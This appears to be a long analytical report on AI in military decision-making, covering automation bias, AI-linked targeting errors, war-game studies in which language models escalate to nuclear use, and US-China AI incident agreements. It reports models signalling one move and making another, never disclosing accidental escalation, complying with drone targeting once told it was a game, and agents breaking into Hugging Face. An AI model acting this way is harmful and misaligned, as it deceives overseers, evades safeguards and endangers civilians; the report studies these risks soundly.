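A commander who sees two flags and assumes they are independent will believe the chance is 69% in all four two-flag cases. This can easily happen with AI. If a chatbot's conclusion goes into a report that another analyst's software later reads, the software may present the same conclusion as a new finding.

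The bombing in Belgrade is an example of checks that shared an error. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that several databases should have shown that the target was the Chinese embassy, but all of them still listed the embassy at its old address. Checking a second database therefore would not have revealed the mistake.

The analyst presumably had some reason to ask about this ship, which would make a flag more likely to be right. If 1 in 20 such ships were guilty, a flagged ship would have a 71% chance of being guilty. But the 95% and 2% are invented. Nobody has published comparable error rates for a chatbot that reads cargo intelligence, so a commander would not know which numbers to use.

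### Software that proposes targets

The analyst's chatbot was an improvised decision-support system, but armed forces also buy systems designed for the job. The best known is the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources on a map and helps staff choose targets. All American combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, now have it, according to an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment.

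In their 2025 paper for SIPRI, Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that such systems can shorten the time for deliberation and favour action. A system built to find targets seldom includes waiting among the options it presents. Its success is also easier to measure when it leads to a strike than when it leads someone to hold back. A commander who gets a ranked list of targets in minutes may feel to blame for any further delay.

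More targets also leave less time to check each one. Suppose ten people each work 12 hours a day and need 20 minutes to check a target properly. Together they can check 360 a day. If software proposes 1,000 a day, they must either leave 640 unchecked or spend only about seven minutes on each of the 1,000. A human still approves every strike, but that approval is a weaker safeguard against errors.

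Something like this may have happened in Iran. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, reportedly killing at least 175 people, about 120 of them children, according to a letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026). Warner, Reed and Coons cite reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the military had used AI to pick thousands of targets and had missed a note that one was a school. These reports don't establish how much the software contributed, and an old map can mislead people without AI, as in Belgrade. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

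The Pentagon is pressing ahead with its AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January 2026, which aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at every classification level. CNN found that different parts of the government were using different AI tools under different safety standards. Its sources said similar errors had happened before and that the services had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

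Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

### Do people check the machine?

A human check is useful only if the person would sometimes disagree with the software. Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades to find out when people do. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch the gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that usually told them when something needed attention. When it failed to do so, they responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer on the same events. When the computer gave wrong instructions, students followed them about 65% of the time, although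 the gauges showed that the instructions were wrong.

The students were not pilots and nobody's life was at stake. But the result suggests that people stop looking at the gauges after they have seen a system work many times, which can make a very reliable system dangerous when it fails.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military version of the problem on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was said to be and how hard the pictures were to identify. They also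 measured how much each participant knew about AI and how much they had used it.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described.

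This matters for a military that is handing out chatbots quickly, because many new users will soon know enough to rely on the software but not enough to know where it fails. The study does not show how they would behave, though. Its participants were ordinary adults making low-stakes guesses about pictures, while an intelligence analyst has training, colleagues and a career to protect. Military training could teach people either to question software or to trust their equipment.

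Automation bias also reduces what a human reviewer adds in the shipping example. Suppose the reviewer is as accurate as the tool but sees its answer first and accepts it without checking half the time. A ship that both the tool and the reviewer flag then has an 8% chance of being guilty. If the reviewer judged the evidence independently, before seeing the tool's answer, the chance would be 69%. That would be a simple change in procedure, but it would take time that a commander may not want to give.

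### The case for using AI anyway

People make terrible mistakes without AI. In December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg mistook a US Navy jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. In July 1988, another American cruiser, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Some of the crew reported that the plane was descending towards them, but the ship's computer had recorded it climbing. More trust in the computer might have saved the airliner. A fair test would therefore compare people with and without AI under the same pressure, but no such test of real crisis decisions exists.

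AI can also find things that people miss. An American firm that used it to study illicit Chinese fentanyl trafficking found twice as many companies involved as human analysts had found without it, according to Fortune (2024). How useful that result is depends on how many of the extra companies were really trafficking. Similarly, in the shipping example, a tool that flags more ships may just produce more false alarms.

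A more promising use is to have AI argue against a conclusion. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs war games, thinks AI could help diplomats identify blind spots and consider what an adversary might do, Tech Brew (2024) reported. A model could list innocent explanations for a ship's cargo, or point out that two reports rely on the same intercept. It would need to examine the original evidence, because a model that reads only the finished report is likely to repeat any errors in it.

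Better models would help too, but less than their accuracy suggests. If the tool in the shipping example flagged only 0.1% of innocent ships, a twentyfold improvement, a flagged ship would still have only a 49% chance of being guilty. Some of that benefit would be lost if people checked less because the tool was so rarely wrong.

AI could also leave more time for thought, as Horowitz argues it could in missile warning. Suppose a commander has ten hours before a ship reaches port, and the staff used to spend six of them gathering information. If software does that work in one hour, the commander has nine hours to think instead of four. The extra five hours are enough to look up the original intercept, telephone a shipping company or even ask the other government, as the United States did with the Yinhe. But if the commander sends the aircraft five hours earlier, there is no more time to think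 than before.

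## How do AI models behave in simulated crises?

An analyst who uses a chatbot to read a ship's cargo records could also ask it what to do about the ship. To find out what advice AI models might give, researchers have put them in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis. The most detailed of these studies is *AI Arms and Influence* by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Three models played 21 games against each other, and in nearly every game at least one model used nuclear weapons. The relevance of this result to real crises depends on how the game worked.

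### The game

Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in all, and the models wrote about 780,000 words explaining their moves. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more warheads and better technology, while the other had a much larger army and a leader known for taking risks.

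On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a signal, which announced what it would do, and an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the following turn. Payne could therefore compare what each model announced, what it did and what its opponent had expected.

The models chose from 30 actions, adapted from an escalation ladder that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven were hostile but non-nuclear, and ten were nuclear. Payne scored the actions from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but showed the models only the descriptions.

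Two rules affected the results. The side that escalated further on a turn usually gained territory, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. The nuclear steps carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which pushed the action one to three steps up the list. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

### Threats, tactical use and strategic attack

In every game, at least one side made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on display. In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons against a military target. In 16 (76%), at least one threatened a strategic attack on cities. Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and an accident turned it into all-out war.

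| Share of each model's games | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (chosen) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (by accident) |

The figures for tactical use may be a little too high. They include every game in which a model chose the first step of tactical use or any higher step, and two of the higher steps are threats against cities, not strikes.

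Claude threatened cities more often than the other models did but never attacked one. When little was at stake, it did what it had signaled 84% of the time. At the middle levels of the escalation ladder, 70% of its actions went further than it had signaled. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time at every level, so its opponents could not easily use those signals to predict what it would do.

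### What deadlines changed

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. In open-ended games, the highest step it reached was typically the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons. With a deadline, its highest step was typically between a threat against cities and a final warning. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

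A player that is behind can wait while turns remain, but waiting on the last turn means losing, so a nuclear strike may look worth the risk. GPT-5.2 gave this reason in a contest over mineral deposits, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories around them. In one scenario, the instructions warned of an imminent nuclear attack and stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they warned that the enemy meant to overthrow the government and that "all options must be considered". A model that used nuclear weapons in either scenario was partly following a hint in its instructions. The contest over minerals is better evidence of the deadline's effect, because its instructions set a 15-turn deadline without mentioning nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still used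 them in both of its games.

### How Gemini misread GPT-5.2

One of the games about the survival of a government had a 20-turn deadline. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional offensive. Its opponent, Gemini, concluded that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it said. Gemini predicted all-out conventional war for turn 19, partly because it expected its own nuclear superiority to frighten GPT-5.2.

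But GPT-5.2 was losing territory, had almost no time left to win it back, and expected Gemini to widen its nuclear attacks. It chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned them into a strategic attack, and the game ended.

Gemini's prediction was reasonable given what it had seen, but it wrongly assumed that GPT-5.2 would keep behaving the same way when it was about to lose. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint may not have been a trick. Payne describes it as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but the reasons he quotes are about the deadline and the lost territory. A human leader could make the same mistake as Gemini about a rival who has backed down before but is now running out of time.

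Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told the other side that an escalation had been unintended, though the instructions invited the models to consider doing so. Their opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted within days that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Why nobody backed down

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest step any of them took was to return forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may be a simpler explanation. A model that conceded would have lost territory and gained little in return, whereas a real government that gives way may save its cities.

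Threats seldom worked. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them, and otherwise held steady or escalated. Opponents backed down even less often after tactical nuclear use, in 18% of cases by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another. He concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance.

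Payne also found that conflict could speed up when both sides believed each other's threats, contrary to a common idea in deterrence theory that credible threats make both sides careful. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible. They reached the nuclear steps on turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. In Schelling's terms, a side that believes a threat sees a higher chance of attack and so has more reason to strike first.

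The evidence for this is thin, though, because each model played only one game against its copy. GPT-5.2 also found its copy highly credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini and its copy distrusted each other and reached the nuclear steps on the first turn. The safest reading is that credibility makes a rival more predictable. Whether that calms a crisis depends on what the rival has credibly threatened or promised to do.

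### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) took a simpler approach with far more data. The research team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping others from acquiring them. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

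The models responded to escalation scenarios without an opponent, recommending one of five options each time: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

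The country that the models advised affected how often they chose a nuclear option more than added pressure did. On average, they chose one in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because real states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, openly threatens early nuclear use. The added pressure consisted of sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. It increased the rate for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

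The models' answers also varied between runs. When a model received the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

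Both the benchmark and Payne's study found that models differ a great deal from one another, that they threaten nuclear force much more readily than they attack cities, and that the details of a scenario can change their choices. The studies report very different rates of nuclear use, below 2% in the benchmark and 95% in Payne's study, but much of the gap comes from what they counted. Payne's 95% is a share of games, each involving about 31 choices, although AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". Payne's appendix lists 28 choices of tactical nuclear use or higher that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or about 11%.

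Low rates of nuclear use add up over a long crisis. If two players each chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently on each turn, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in a total of 31 choices would be 47%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game itself, since Payne's models faced an opponent, could fall behind and gained territory by escalating.

### Earlier and newer models

Payne's work followed two studies from 2024 that are now mainly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in simulated conflicts among several countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead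 Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). That paper also describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models and found that better reasoning did not remove the danger.

In the other 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark included a human group for comparison. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether the experts would have been more careful with nuclear weapons than the models.

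Newer models have since overtaken those in all these studies. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a blog post from November, describes an informal test of some of them. In one situation, an enemy was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it was a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 21 when they came from a fictional country and in 27 when they were Chinese. In a separate confrontation between the United States and China, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China.

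This was a small test, and Fitoussi did not find the pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same family. But an American planner and a Chinese planner who described the same crisis to Sonnet 5.5 might get opposite advice. Newer models are therefore not necessarily more even-handed, and a result for one model may not hold even for others in its family.

### Is it only a game?

The models may escalate because they recognise that they are playing a game. Nobody dies in Payne's simulation, and a player of a strategy game is supposed to try to win. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) provides some evidence for this from a different task. Models that had refused to find targets in drone and satellite images complied once the testers made them think it was a game. If models escalate for this reason, they might be more careful in a real crisis than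 in a test. But a planner may write very similar prompts for a war game and a real operation, and the model may not be able to tell them apart.

The design of a game also shapes its outcome. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tried three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers. They report that the models found a way out of the crisis in the first version, despite some nuclear demonstrations, and again in the second, when one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, that side had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

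League and Dawson can't be sure which difference from Payne's game mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their models described moves freely instead of choosing from a list. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and contains much less about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public to deter attack, but voice their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts.

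These explanations can both be true. Training could give a model many arguments for escalation, and an objective could determine when it uses them. Language can also affect what models recommend. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models in different languages, and some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

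Human players also escalate in war games. In June 1983, a few months before Able Archer, American officials played a game called Proud Prophet, which ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. League and Dawson note that war games push human players towards action. Unless people play Payne's game under the same rules, nobody can tell how much of the 95% is due to the models and how much to the game.

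Models' escalation is still a concern even though people also escalate in war games. The officials who played Proud Prophet took part in a debriefing and could learn from the shock, but a model that has destroyed a simulated city in one conversation usually starts the next with no memory of it.

### Advice without authority

No government is known to let a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and most nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control. AI Frontiers argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, would never give up the most important decision of their lives. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which was for nuclear decisions. The argument is persuasive about the final order. Even Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

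But models already shape what analysts and planners tell their commanders, as in the case of the Chinese ship. A president who never consults a model may still receive options that a staff officer drafted with one. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can worsen human blind spots and overload leaders with information during a crisis. Automation bias could make it harder for leaders to reject a confidently worded recommendation.

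For this kind of use, the benchmark's finding about unstable answers may matter more than Payne's 95%. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five. If three officers ask it separately, there is a 49% chance that at least one will get that recommendation. An officer who asks only once cannot know that the model usually advises something else. Asking several times would reveal this, but not a bias present in every answer. For example, League and Dawson found in a set of Napoleonic games that France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever was happening in the game.

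Tests in simulated crises can help a defence ministry choose and scrutinise its software. They can show whether a model's advice changes with the name of the country, whether it ever suggests a concession, and whether a deadline makes its advice reckless. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, thinks that the proper use of open-ended games today is to stress-test models, and that no game run with language models should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. Rivals could run similar tests. League and Dawson suggest that a state that knew what software its adversary used might better predict the adversary's decisions. That could prevent some miscalculations, but could cause others if the state trusted the prediction and the adversary's leaders ignored their software's advice.

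The chance of war depends on what leaders do with a model's advice, and the models in these games did not advise anyone. Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on Cuba in October 1962, but he chose a blockade. A more useful experiment would put human teams through the same crisis, some with a model's help and some without, and compare how often each group escalated and how well it understood the other side. The experiment would still lack real stakes, but it would test whether a model that readily threatens nuclear force makes the people it advises more willing to do the same, or makes them trust it less.

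## Which agreements could lower the danger?

A government can guard against some mistakes on its own, by testing its software or making analysts mark which parts of a report a chatbot wrote. Other mistakes are harder to correct without a rival's help, because only the rival knows whether an intrusion was an accident or how far its own research has got.

No single agreement would deal with every kind of mistake.

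| What goes wrong | What an agreement could provide | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A government takes an accident or an exercise for an attack | Hotlines, prompt notices, rules for close encounters | Deliberate provocation, and notices that nobody believes |
| Leaders think they have only minutes to act | Human control of nuclear use, lower readiness | Bad information reaching the humans in control |
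| A government fears what a rival will be able to do later | Verified limits, shared access to AI | Promises that a stronger state can break |
| A rival may have a capability that outsiders can't see | Inspections, checks built into chips | Discoveries made on computers that inspectors don't know about |

### What the Cold War agreements did

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy, and Khrushchev announced his final retreat over the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype hotline. Its first serious use came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours, when it sped up both a reassurance and a threat. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to reassure Moscow by explaining why American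 aircraft were suddenly heading towards the ship. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing into Syria.

Governments have also left such lines unused. In October 1973, during another Arab-Israeli war, American officials raised the alert level of their forces worldwide without telling Moscow, because they wanted the Soviets to notice and worry. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between their armies, and India admitted the accident only two days later.

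Rules for close encounters have a better record. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer Walker twice in two days. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to stay clear of each other's formations, stop aiming weapons at each other's ships and use shared signals. Their officers met every year to review complaints. In October 1973 about 150 American and Soviet warships were in the Mediterranean without a serious collision, although the agreement wasn't the only reason, since neither government wanted a fight. The agreement also couldn't prevent deliberate collisions, such as those in February 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

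The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each had to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, unidentified objects on its warning screens, or signs of interference with its warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. A state that lost control of a weapon also had to try to make it harmless. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up centres staffed around the clock, and from 1988 they used these centres to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

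A notice helps only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying the Russian government, but the message never reached the radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. The threshold for giving notice matters too. From 1987 European and North American states had to give six weeks' notice of military exercises involving at least 13,000 troops. A headquarters exercise such as Able Archer would have fallen below that threshold.

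### Calls that China did not take

American officials have often struggled to reach Beijing in a crisis. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin declined to speak to President Bill Clinton for a week, although the two countries had set up a line between their leaders the year before. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, complained that the hotlines to China rang in empty rooms. After the American military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

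Poor staffing only partly explains why China leaves calls unanswered. Refusing a call is a way to show anger, and Chinese leaders may want to agree on a position before anyone speaks. Chinese officers have also argued that safety rules make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, much as seat belts might encourage people to drive faster. An American president whose call goes unanswered can't tell why, and may take the silence as a sign that China is preparing to fight.

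### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both called the talks constructive, as Xu and Yang reported in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (2024). But according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while China saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship.

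That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but they provided no way to check compliance. Official AI talks then lapsed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls this gap remarkable.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The first session of the new dialogue took place in New York as part of trade negotiations,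 according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Both governments published the result after Xi visited Washington later that week. The Chinese version, released by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh. In it, the two countries promise an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same, except that the technology is called "super intelligence" and the next exchange is due "by November".

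The last item on the Chinese list is an agreement between the two countries' militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This promise may matter more in a crisis, because military officers, rather than Treasury officials, would be watching the other side's ships and missiles.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as telling CNBC afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

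The Chinese account is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military operations, the AI dialogue or the incident channel. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it is close to what Xi said. But without a joint text, the two governments could later disagree about what they promised.

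Neither government seems to have published anything about a separate November session of the AI dialogue. They may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as that session, or the session may have been delayed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### What would set off an alert?

The terms of the incident channel are still vague. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what a notice should contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not cover who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

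An agreement to report AI incidents could miss dangerous ones, as two cases from 2026 show. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is not a Chinese company, so Washington might have seen no reason to tell Beijing. But the same agents could have reached a Chinese network a day later. The false report about the Chinese ship arose because an analyst trusted a chatbot. No model had escaped control, so the report might not have counted as an AI incident. The 1971 agreement dealt with this problem by requiring notice whenever there was a risk of nuclear war, whatever the cause. A similar rule for AI might cover any system that had entered, or might soon enter, the other country's military networks, power grid or satellites.

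Lonergan sees the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not restrain AI development or change the balance of AI power, and they include no enforcement or verification. But Lonergan sees some value in making each side less opaque to the other, which might reduce the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation. It seems fair to judge a hotline by that standard, and to ask whether anyone would use it, rather than fault it for failing to stop an arms race.

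Countries may hesitate to report an escaped model, because an alert would reveal something about what the model can do and how badly its owner guarded it. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, although by November he said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

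Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a military network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. An early notice from Washington would be more convincing than an admission after they complain, since a spy would seldom want to warn the target. If Washington would send an early notice after 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, receiving one would raise the officials' estimate of the probability that this was an accident from 50% to 92%.

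But once the channel exists, hearing nothing would, with the same numbers, lower the chance that the incident was an accident from 50% to about 30%. If governments use the channel only some of the time, the accidents they don't report could therefore look more like attacks than they would without it. Officials in Washington might also stay silent because no company had told them about an accident. An international channel therefore needs a domestic rule that makes companies report such accidents to their government within hours.

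The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have traditionally exchanged test messages every hour to check that the line is staffed and working. An AI channel run by trade officials would need a similar routine and a fast way to reach the people who control military forces. The two sides could also agree on what to do after an alert, such as shutting down the agents, sharing the addresses of the computers involved and sending a second message at a fixed time.

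### What human control leaves out

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and China joined the United States in a similar statement in 2024. The other five nuclear states (Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel) have made no comparably formal pledge. They include the states that Horowitz thinks have the most reason to automate.

The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software used to detect an attack, sort intelligence or draft options for leaders. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have kept the pledge. Petrov's computer would have been allowed too, since it only advised. The agreement that Bessent described has the same gap. It would not have covered the operation against the Chinese ship, which humans prepared and would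 have carried out.

American policy has at times gone further. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as carrying them out. An American-led declaration on military AI included similar language in February 2023, but the version other states endorsed that November did not.

Extending a pledge to decision support is difficult because nobody wants to give up the benefits. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests the two sides agree on red lines instead. One might be that no warning of a nuclear attack reaches a leader based on AI analysis alone, though a rival couldn't verify this from outside. Another might forbid attempts to break into the other side's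 nuclear command networks, which would require spy agencies to give up a source of intelligence.

An agreement may do little to lower the danger if it can be reversed quickly and can't be checked. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side could check the other's computers. Storing warheads apart from missiles does more, because a rival has a chance of seeing crews put them back together. But it also means giving up the ability to fire quickly, so a government that doubts its forces would survive an attack is unlikely to agree to it.

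Human control is still worth having because it rules out a fully automatic launch and keeps someone like Petrov in the system. But how much that person can do depends on time, independent evidence and superiors who will listen, and no government has made an international promise about those.

### Limits that a rival could check

Hotlines do little for a government that fears what it would have to accept to keep the peace once its rival is far ahead in AI. It needs to know that the rival won't make a sudden leap, or won't exploit one. Inspections could help even if they missed much of what the rival was doing.

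In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize, the declining state fought if it saw more than a 20% chance of a large shift in power. Suppose its estimate starts at 30%, and inspectors have a 60% chance of finding a hidden programme that could cause such a shift, if one exists. If they find nothing, the estimate falls to about 15%, and peace becomes the better choice even though the rival could still be cheating.

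For nuclear forces, inspectors could count missiles and look under their covers. Americans and Russians did this under New START until 2020, though the treaty didn't expire until 2026. For AI, the usual proposal is to limit the computing power used to train a single model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit described how this might work. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each snapshot came from a permitted training run. Inspectors could check this by repeating small parts of the run.

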